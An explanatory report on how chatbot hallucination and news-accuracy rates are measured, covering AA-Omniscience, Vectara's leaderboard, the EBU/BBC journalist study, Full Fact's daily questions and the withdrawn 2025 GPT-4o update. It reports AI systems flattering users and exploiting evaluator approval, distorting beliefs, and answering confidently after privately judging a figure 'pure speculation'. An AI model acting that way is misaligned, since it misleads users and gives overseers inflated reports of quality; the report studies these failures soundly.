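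Later results fit the argument better. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The lower rate added about two points to its Intelligence Index score. Developers may have responded to the incentive, but they could also have reduced guessing for other reasons, or specifically on questions like those in the benchmark.

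A more practical objection is that users may not want a model that often declines to answer. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 provides some evidence for this. The model abstained more than any other in the card's comparison, and staff who tried it before release complained that it hedged too much on factual questions. A company that wants people to enjoy its product therefore has a reason to accept some guessing, regardless of what benchmarks reward.

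A model that abstains on a test may also still guess elsewhere. During Sonnet 5's training, Anthropic found an exchange in which a user asked for the total price of three water heaters and told the model to reply with only the dollar figure. The model had no access to the catalogue it needed and called one estimate "pure speculation" in its private reasoning, but it still answered $8,400. The user's instruction had effectively forbidden the model from saying that it did not know, which AA-Omniscience explicitly invites models to do.

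Threshold scoring also requires a model to estimate accurately how likely it is to be right. Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance of being right but is right only half the time. With a threshold of 75%, it would answer and lose an average of one point per question. The low score would correctly reveal the overconfidence, but stating the threshold would not have helped the model avoid the loss.

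*Innovation* (2026) criticizes the theory behind the first step. It examines an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, and points out that the framework does not include a concept of truth as such. In that framework, a statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the collection of documents from which the training data come. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. A hallucination in this sense is closer to an unsupported statement than to a factual error. The argument about scoring does not depend on this framework, because guessing raises the expected score under accuracy-only scoring however one defines a fact.

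### What changed for Gemini 4 Argon

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original question set with version 1.1. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, which developers could have used in training. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models' net scores are lower on the new one.

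Such a change can confuse readers. Published figures put Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate at about 15% in October and 4% in November, so a reader might conclude that Google had cut the model's hallucinations by almost three-quarters in a month.

Different settings cannot explain the fall. Reasoning effort does affect the rate on this test. Artificial Analysis reported 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), compared with 4.2% at medium effort. But Argon was tested at high effort both in Artificial Analysis' launch evaluation of September 30, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and for the 4% on the current leaderboard. A change of grader cannot explain the fall either. Artificial Analysis has changed the grader twice, but the latest change, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, came in August, before it tested Argon. The fall is also too large to be chance. If Argon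 answers half of the questions correctly, the margin of error on its 4% is about one percentage point either way.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* page shows that the launch score used version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, which included the original AA-Omniscience. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience arrived with the next major version of the index in October, and Artificial Analysis was reporting 4% for Argon by the end of that month. Given this timing, the new questions are the most likely explanation for at least part of the fall.

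Removing easy questions would not have caused the drop, though. The formula leaves out correct answers, so if Argon had answered those questions correctly, deleting them would not change its hallucination rate. The new and corrected questions matter more. If the original answer key was wrong, the grader would have marked a correct answer as a hallucination. Suppose Argon got half of the original 6,000 questions right, so that its 15% rate meant 450 wrong answers on the other 3,000. To bring the rate down to 4%, about 330 of those would have to come from faulty questions, or one in 18 of all the questions. That seems high but not impossible for questions that an AI system wrote.

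Google may also have updated Argon before its wider release, since on September 30 only selected users had access. Running the same copy of Argon on both versions of the test would show how much of the fall came from the change in the test. Artificial Analysis publishes that comparison for models' net scores, but a net score combines changes in right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how much the new test changed the hallucination rate.

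Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. GPT-6 Astra's 51% in September came from the original test and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% in November came from version 1.1, so the higher figure does not show that the newer model guesses more. Claude's net score rose from 43 for Fable 5.1 on the original questions to 67 for Fable 5.2 on the new ones. That gain is probably real, because most models do worse on the new questions, and it may be larger than 24 points.

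### Vectara's test of summaries

On Vectara's leaderboard, each model summarizes a document. A detection model then checks whether the document supports the summary, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail. The test therefore detects statements the document doesn't support, rather than the factual errors that AA-Omniscience counts.

The original version, which began in 2023, used 1,000 short documents, according to SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard*. By October 2025, Ant Group's Finix S1-32B had the lowest hallucination rate at 0.6%, followed by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.7%, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. That is a difference of one summary in 1,000. The margin of error for each model was about half a percentage point either way, so the order of the leading models meant very little.

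Vectara gave this clustering at the top as a reason for replacing the documents. Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard* describes the new set as more than 7,700 articles, including complex texts from fields such as law, medicine and finance. The articles run from 50 to 24,000 words, according to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*.

AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that the new dataset was released on November 19, 2025, and that the best score that day was 3.3%. The best score five weeks earlier had been 0.6%, so the lowest published hallucination rate rose more than fivefold without any model getting worse. Comparing an old model's October score with a new model's December score would therefore wrongly suggest a sharp decline in quality.

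Longer summaries probably account for some of the increase, since they raise any response-level rate. But at the same error rate per statement, length alone would explain the whole increase only if the summaries had more than five times as many statements. Otherwise, harder documents must have contributed. Vectara also changed the prompt's wording and perhaps the detection model, since SourcePulse lists version 2.1 for the old leaderboard and DEV.co lists version 2.3 for the new one.

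The new test separates models better. With 7,700 articles, the margin of error on a score of 3.3% is about 0.4 percentage points.

### How good Vectara's judge is

The detection model is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). Unlike the general-purpose AI graders in most other tests, it only compares a text with its source, and it uses so little compute that it can check thousands of summaries from each model.

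Vectara reported in *HHEM 2.1* that this version of its detector was better at detecting hallucinations than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now old models. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which presents work that Vectara staff took part in, later compared detectors with human labels on FaithBench, a set of summaries from ten language models. Specialised detectors such as HHEM struggled to match these labels. The researchers got much closer by showing a general-purpose model several other summaries of the same article, with hallucinations marked by people, before asking it to judge a new one.

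FaithBench is deliberately difficult, so HHEM is probably more accurate on ordinary summaries. If HHEM flagged only 0.6% of Finix's summaries on the old leaderboard, it wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of them, so its specificity there was at least about 99.4%. But the score doesn't show how many unsupported summaries HHEM missed. If it caught half of them and raised no false alarms, Finix's true rate was 1.2%.

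HHEM could also have favoured some models over others. If one model's unsupported statements are obvious and another's are subtle, the second will rank higher even if both make the same number. Neither comparison with other detectors shows how accurate HHEM is on the new articles, where the relevant sentence may be thousands of words into the text.

Outsiders cannot easily check Vectara's figures. Vectara has not released the new articles, though this makes it harder for developers to train on them. The current judge is a commercial product offered through Vectara's own service. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection Commercial vs Open Source a Deep Dive* says that the free version performs differently on long texts because its base model was trained mainly on short ones. A researcher who ran the free version on 24,000-word articles could therefore get different results even if Vectara had made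 no mistake.

That article also recommends the commercial version to businesses with critical applications, and it mentions that the leaderboard uses the same model. Vectara therefore benefits when people trust the detector, and when they believe that even the best models still hallucinate. This does not mean that Vectara favours any particular model, and it had a good statistical reason for making the test harder. But because Vectara sells the detector, others should also measure how well it works.

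### Different winners, and the errors users see

The leaders differ from one measure to the next.

| Measure | Date | Leading model | What a high rank rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience accuracy (v1.1) | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | Knowing obscure facts |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate (v1.1) | November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.2% | Declining when unable to answer correctly |
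| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate (original) | September 2026 | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% | The same, even for a model that knows very little |
| Vectara, original documents | October 2025 | Finix S1-32B, 0.6% | Keeping to a short text |

These skills are largely separate. A model with little knowledge can still summarise a page faithfully, because everything it needs is on the page. Wider knowledge may make a model more likely to add something true that the page does not mention.

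The error rate users encounter can be far from either figure. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-5 at high effort in 2025, the model answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all the questions incorrectly. OpenAI found major errors in 4.8% of answers from essentially the same model on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing available. OpenAI's grader may have missed some errors, but most of the gap comes from the questions. Artificial Analysis used leading models' results on its questions to make sure the final set was hard, and the test includes questions that few people ask ChatGPT, such as the heating value of coal coke.

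Vectara's task is closer to what people do every day, but it is only one task. A lawyer who asks for a contract summary may care most that no clause is left out, and a summary that omits one still passes the test if it invents nothing. The lawyer may also ask follow-up questions that the contract does not answer. Vectara's score does not cover the replies, and AA-Omniscience's covers them only if the model has to answer from memory.

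## Journalists and fact-checkers grading chatbot answers

The leaderboards rely on AI graders, which can miss errors that a specialist would catch. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC had 271 journalists grade chatbots' answers about the news. The journalists found at least one "significant issue" in 45% of the answers. Many issues involved links and sources, and only 17% of answers had significant factual inaccuracies, or 20% counting misquotations.

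### How the broadcasters ran the test

The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. They shared 30 core questions based on what audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". The project team favoured stories that most broadcasters had covered, but did not pick questions for their difficulty.

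Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

The journalists graded 2,709 answers to the core questions, on which the headline percentages are based, and 353 answers to extra questions that some broadcasters had added. They rated each answer on five criteria:

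- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotes
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources supported the claims
- whether the answer kept opinion separate from fact
- whether it added opinions to the broadcaster's own reporting
- whether it gave a non-expert enough context

On accuracy, "some issues" meant minor errors that would not materially mislead a reader, and "significant issues" meant errors that could. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

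### What the 45% contains

The table shows the share of answers with a significant issue. The last four columns are calculated from the published counts, and the accuracy column leaves out misquotations.

| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | Accuracy | Context | Opinion as fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% | 6% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% | 6% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% | 8% |
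| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% | 6% |

Gemini has by far the worst overall result, and without it the overall figure would be about 34%. However, it has the fewest significant inaccuracies. If misquotations are counted as inaccuracies, all four assistants have similar rates, between 18% and 22%, because Gemini misquoted people more often than the others. Journalists found significant problems with the quotes in 20% of the Gemini answers that contained quotes, compared with 4% for Copilot.

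Gemini's sourcing problems had two main causes. 42% of its answers linked to no specific page, which counted as a significant sourcing issue even if everything in the answer was true. False or uncheckable attribution affected 54%. For example, Gemini repeatedly credited CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, in an answer about the Los Angeles fires, but none of its five links led to CBC.

The EBU and BBC suggest that the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources may have caused the false attributions, with Gemini naming the broadcaster as a source without using its material. Most people presumably don't type such an instruction, so they may see fewer false attributions than the journalists did. The instruction is less likely to explain the missing links.

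In its headline announcing the results, EBU (2025) claimed that assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time". That overstates the finding, because a true answer without a link does not misrepresent anything.

But 17% understates how often an answer contains an error of any size, because another 31% of answers had only minor inaccuracies. The total, 48%, is the closest figure in the study to a response-level rate of factual error, and it is slightly higher than the 45% in the headline.

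The BBC's earlier test, from December 2024, found significant issues of some kind in 51% of answers. This figure does not show how many answers were wholly accurate, because an accurate answer can lack context and an answer with no significant issue can still contain a small mistake. Tech.co's *Study* (2025) confused the two measures when it told readers to expect "wholly accurate information" from only one prompt in two. By coincidence, the journalists in the later study rated almost exactly half of the answers as completely accurate.

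### Whether the assistants had improved

Among the chatbot answers the BBC graded, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. The EBU and BBC present this as a sign of improvement but note small differences in method.

In both tests, the BBC used the same four assistants, had its journalists grade the answers, and let the assistants access its website. But the questions and product versions were different.

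The first round had 362 answers and the second had 237. If the answers were independent, the margin of error on the 14-point drop would be about 8 points either way, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, with a margin of about 7 points, so that drop could be due to chance. The true margins are wider, because all four assistants answered the same questions and a hard question could lead several of them to make mistakes.

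The new questions were probably easier. Coordinating 22 broadcasters meant choosing the questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories. In a later test by Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots on news, chatbots made errors on 44% of breaking-news prompts and 26% of "evergreen" ones, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. At those rates, switching a third of the questions from breaking news to evergreen would lower the error rate by 6 percentage points, as much as the BBC's whole improvement in accuracy.

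The change of product versions, by contrast, probably made the second-round results worse. The BBC used ChatGPT Enterprise and the paid Pro versions of Copilot and Perplexity in the first round, but free versions of all the assistants in the second, so the assistants may have improved more than the comparison suggests. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, and its accuracy did not improve.

Links are easier to compare because counting them takes no judgement. In the first round, 25 of the BBC's answers, most of them from Gemini, had no direct link to a source. In the second round, only one BBC answer lacked a direct link, but 42% of Gemini's answers across all the broadcasters did. The assistants were more likely to include links when they answered in English, so the BBC's progress is weak evidence of progress in other languages.

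### What expert graders catch

Journalists who cover a subject can spot errors that most readers would miss. Perplexity's answer to Czech Radio was that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor permits it. ChatGPT's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT was that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. The number 25 was right, but scientists had studied only 29 of the 219 in detail, so the answer made the effect of climate change look far smaller than the evidence suggested.

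Sourcing errors are also easy to miss because a reader has to open the link to find them. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, described "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but do not support its claims. A user who never opens the links might well give such an answer a thumbs-up.

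Counting errors doesn't show how much harm they do. The UK government's AI Security Institute had people research political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and tested their beliefs before and after. Their knowledge increased by almost exactly the same amount with either tool, so people can evidently learn from answers that contain mistakes, at least on the four issues in that experiment. The broadcasters did not have journalists grade search results or human-written answers in the same way, so it is hard to say whether 45% is worse than the alternatives.

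### How far to trust the journalists' grades

The project team anonymised the answers, so the journalists were not told which assistant had written each one. Some may have guessed, since Perplexity often added long lists of links and Copilot gave the shortest answers. Anonymity makes it harder to favour one company, but it does not correct for a general dislike of chatbots, because every answer came from one.

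Broadcasters have an interest in the result, since assistants may draw audiences away from their websites. The EBU and BBC use the findings to argue for more control over how AI companies use publishers' content, and for prominent links back to it. CBC/Radio-Canada, which supplied two of the 22 participants, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In July 2026 the EBU called for enforceable accountability from AI companies, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) quotes the 45% figure in reporting that call.

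This interest probably affected the choice of criteria more than the individual grades. Publishers lose visitors when an answer has no link to the source, and the test counts a missing link as a significant issue even when the answer is correct. One of the five criteria covers only opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster.

The journalists' accuracy grades do not look unusually harsh. Journalists found significant inaccuracies in 20% of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI, which has no incentive to exaggerate its model's errors, used an AI grader that found major errors in 20.6% of answers from the same model, GPT-4o, on ordinary ChatGPT prompts. The close match is partly luck, because the questions and the definitions of a serious error were different.

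Consistency between graders is a bigger concern. Journalists found a significant issue in 26% of answers at one broadcaster and 67% at another. The share with significant accuracy problems, including misquotations, ranged from 8% to 40%. Each broadcaster graded about 120 core answers, so a rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 9 points, and chance cannot explain the whole range. Assistants may perform worse in some languages, or journalists in some newsrooms may grade more strictly. It is hard to tell which, because the EBU and BBC supplied shared instructions and examples but report no agreement rate or kappa for journalists grading the same answer.

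The broadcasters also checked whether the evidence supported each significant issue their journalists had flagged. They describe no similar check for significant issues the journalists had missed, so the published rates could be too low for the same reason as Pieces' rate.

### News tests in 2026

The broadcasters do not appear to have repeated their study in 2026. NPR, the US public radio network and one of the 22 participants, ran a different test with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

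This is encouraging, but it does not show that the 45% figure has fallen. NPR and NewsGuard tested whether chatbots would repeat known falsehoods, while most of the broadcasters' questions did not involve one, so a chatbot could reject every piece of propaganda and still give an outdated death toll for an earthquake.

Forum AI's results also show how far a broad failure rate can exceed the rate of factual errors. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the election answers therefore failed without containing a factual error.

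Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* found at least one error in 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's across all topics. In the broadcasters' study a year earlier, ChatGPT had the highest number of significant inaccuracies of the four assistants it tested, and Gemini had the lowest. The models had changed between the two studies, but so had the questions and graders. Forum AI used AI judges that agreed with an expert consensus 86% of the time, so misjudged answers could account for a good part of ChatGPT's 9% rate.

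### Full Fact's daily questions

In most of these tests, chatbots answered each question once. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, designed its benchmark to test whether chatbots give the same answer from day to day.

The benchmark followed a smaller trial in which Full Fact (2026) asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several gave misinformation, in some cases even after Full Fact had published an article debunking the claim. Google replied that Full Fact had used "out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel" and that Gemini debunked the claims when Google tried them on the Gemini website. X, whose chatbot is Grok, did not respond.

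Google's objection is reasonable, because a model reached through a developer interface may lack the search tools and instructions it has on the public website. But Google's own check is also weak evidence, because a chatbot that gives a wrong answer half the time will often pass a single retest.

For its benchmark, Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that there were five models. Fact-checkers then graded the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. These questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The fact-checkers assessed factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on political questions.

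Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, describes the results as mixed, which is milder than the headline in Disrupts. The models answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the main piece of misinformation about the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave one answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

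A model could be wrong one day and right the next. Over ten weeks of daily questions, Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. These cases were few, but someone who asked on the wrong day would have had no way of knowing. The Open Data Institute, which tested 11 models on questions about British public services, also found high variance and inconsistency and warned that these undermine trust.

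Full Fact also has a stake in the subject, since it argues for independent scrutiny of AI companies and offers to provide it. But unlike most companies, it publishes its questions and the chatbots' answers, so others can check its judgements.

### What one day's test can miss

A chatbot can answer the same question differently a minute later because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Its answers can also change when websites publish new pages that alter the search results, or when companies update their models, sometimes without announcing it. Asking questions daily captures all of these changes together. To separate them, a tester would also have to ask each question several times on the same day.

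Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 100 questions and it gets 20 wrong. It always fails on 10 of the questions, fails half the time on another 20, and never fails on the remaining 70. If the auditor repeats the test the next day, about 5 of the wrong answers will become right and about 5 of the right ones will become wrong. The total could easily be anywhere from 16 to 24 without any change in the chatbot. A company that scored 24% in spring and 16% in autumn could advertise a one-third reduction in errors that was entirely due to chance.

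The usual formula gives a margin of error of 7.8 points on the auditor's 20%, for a range of about 12% to 28%. This already allows for the random choice of words, as long as each answer varies independently. It does not allow for bad days, when a faulty update or poor search results affect many answers at once. If the chatbot's true error rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin becomes:

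1.96 × √(0.11/*n* + 0.05/(*n* × *d*) + 0.0009/*d*)

Here *n* is the number of questions and *d* is the number of days on which the auditor asks all of them. The 0.11 measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, the 0.05 how much answers to the same question vary between runs, and the 0.0009 (0.03 squared) how much overall results vary from day to day. With 100 questions and one day, the margin is 9.8 points, so the range widens to about 10% to 30%.

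| Questions | Days | Margin of error (points either way) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 400 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 22 | 1 | 17.7 |
| 22 | 70 | 13.9 |

In this example, repeating 100 questions for ten days improves the estimate about as much as asking 400 questions once. Repetition helps much less when there are few questions. Even after 70 days, a 22-question test like Full Fact's would leave a margin of error of nearly 14 points on the chatbot's error rate for questions of that kind. Full Fact's design is therefore good for finding unstable answers but poor for estimating an overall error rate.

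The broadcasters' study is similarly limited because its 2,709 answers cover only 30 questions. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 2 points on the 45%, based on the number of answers. But excluding sourcing, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup to 48% for whether Trump was starting a trade war. Given that spread, a different set of 30 questions could plausibly have moved the overall rate, excluding sourcing, by three or four points in either direction. The broadcasters collected their answers over 18 days, which would have reduced the effect of any single bad day.

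## The GPT-4o update that scored well with users and was withdrawn

Broadcasters and fact-checkers can grade only a few thousand answers by hand. OpenAI can collect far more ratings from ChatGPT users, who can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, though many won't have checked it first. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly because users in a trial had liked it. Three days after the rollout finished, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

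### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, briefly explains that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin". He preferred OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

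The longer account describes how OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

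OpenAI wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift toward flattery, which is a weaker claim than the common one that thumbs ratings were entirely to blame. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from them.

### Why the update shipped

OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, tracking their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used the product. These users seemed to like the new version.

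Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each model before launch, said that the model "felt" slightly off. The testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no launch test for it. It did have tests for hallucination, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

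OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores against a few people's unease. It went with the scores, and later called this "the wrong call". It did not publish the A/B test's size, length or results, so it's hard to say whether users preferred the update strongly or only slightly.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

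According to OpenAI, the withdrawn model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company did not publish a factual error rate for it. Agreeing with a user's false belief is a factual error, so the update probably made some answers less accurate, but no one has measured how many.

### How a click becomes a reward

The ratings come from people who choose to click. They may be unusually pleased, unusually annoyed or just in the habit of rating things.

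A click also rates the answer as a whole. The user may like its tone or length, or like that it agrees with them. Its accuracy affects the click only if the user can judge it.

Users do not rate the replies a model writes during training. As Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who's in Charge?*, developers commonly train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people would favour. OpenAI has not described how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward for GPT-4o. But any predictor trained on such ratings will tend to give high scores to whatever users rate highly, including agreement, and the assistant then learns to produce more of it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as ones that may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of giving better answers.

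For example, suppose a plain-spoken assistant makes errors in 10% of its answers and a flattering version makes them in 12%. Users notice a quarter of the errors and always mark those answers down. They approve of 80% of the plain version's other answers and 85% of the flattering version's. The plain version gets 78% approval and the flattering one gets 82.5%, despite its higher error rate. The flattering version's approval would fall to 78% only if about a third of its answers contained errors. If users noticed every error, the two versions would have equal approval once the flattering one made errors in about 15% of its answers.

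A small change in the weight of a reward signal can also have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 30% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.69. If they count for 35%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.705 to 0.695. A developer who made several modest changes could end up rewarding flattery over candor without any single change looking dangerous.

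An A/B test may miss the problem because it often relies on the same kind of approval that caused it. Averages can also hide rare harms. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, and found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000. Even if all those users switched from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the approval rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points, assuming they rated answers as often as other users.

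### Ratings of flattering answers

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested whether people prefer flattery by randomly assigning who received it. In one, 804 people read about a personal dispute from a Reddit forum where members judge who is in the wrong, and imagined themselves as the poster. The forum had judged against the poster, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read either GPT-4o's reply or a version rewritten in the same style to agree with the forum.

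In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table compares the flattering version's ratings with the other version's.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |
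| Trust in the AI's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in its morals | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

The differences in ratings are modest. In the live experiment, the estimated effect on quality ratings was about half a point on a seven-point scale. But a company comparing two versions of a product would be pleased with a 9% gain, and the rating alone would give it no reason to suspect that the better-liked version gave worse advice.

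The flattering model also changed what people believed. If an answer convinces someone that they were right, they have less reason to rate it poorly, so the rating partly reflects how well the answer persuaded them.

The live experiment is limited as evidence about flattery because the comparison model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being praised. A third group with a balanced model would have helped to separate the two effects. The live conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so there was no independent verdict on which model was right. The experiments are convincing evidence that people reward agreement, but weaker evidence about how people rate false statements of fact.

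Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* under the same title, reporting three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. They found that a single interaction with a sycophantic model reduced people's willingness to take responsibility for a conflict.

### Thumbs ratings on real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, used AI to classify more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over a personal decision each had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

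They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, approval was again above average. Where users had acted on Claude's advice in a way that conflicted with their values, approval was well below average, and they often expressed regret. In examples from the wider study, users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then told it "it wasn't me". People therefore rate an assistant lower for harm they recognise, but someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory usually doesn't recognise any harm and may be grateful.

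This evidence is observational, so it does not show that the distortion caused the approval. Someone with a grand theory may approve of any assistant that engages with it, and the researchers could not observe how the same person would have rated a more sceptical reply. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, and the AI classifier made mistakes.

The researchers also tested whether a preference model would pass this bias on. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, such as a user asking Claude to make a moral judgement for them, and generated 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then picked replies using a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Relying on it more heavily barely changed the share of problematic replies. This is better than raw thumbs ratings would suggest and fits OpenAI's claim that other reward signals can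 hold flattery in check, though the preference model did not correct the problem.

### Whether users notice errors

Flattery is an unusually hard case, because the user wants to believe it. People might be better at judging ordinary facts.

Analysis Group (2026), a consulting firm, describes a literature review by Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey that distinguishes three behaviours researchers often confuse. Skepticism is recognising that an answer is wrong or needs checking, verification is checking it, and reliance is using it in a decision. A thumbs-up doesn't show which of these happened. A user might doubt an answer, check it, find it wrong and still give it a thumbs-up because it pointed them to a useful website.

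Some evidence suggests that people can spot errors and that their approval depends partly on whether an answer is true, at least when they are asked to judge accuracy. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people answers that were genuine, slightly hallucinated or badly hallucinated, with or without a warning that answers might be inaccurate. Participants rated the genuine answers as the most accurate and the badly hallucinated ones as the least, and their likes and dislikes followed the same pattern. The warning helped them detect hallucinations without making them much more doubtful of genuine answers.

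*When Hallucinations Travel* examined people's decisions rather than their ratings of accuracy. In two experiments, with 295 and 242 participants, people read standardised information and then a reply from an AI before choosing a medication. In the larger experiment, stronger hallucinations changed how participants understood a risk and how they weighed the timing of a drug's effects. Reading the standardised information first did not fully protect them.

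People also differ greatly in whether they check answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave participants fact-checking tools and found that some always used them and others never did. An average thumbs rating therefore mixes ratings from people who checked the answer with ratings from people who didn't. If the share of raters who check changes, the average can change even though the answers are no better or worse.

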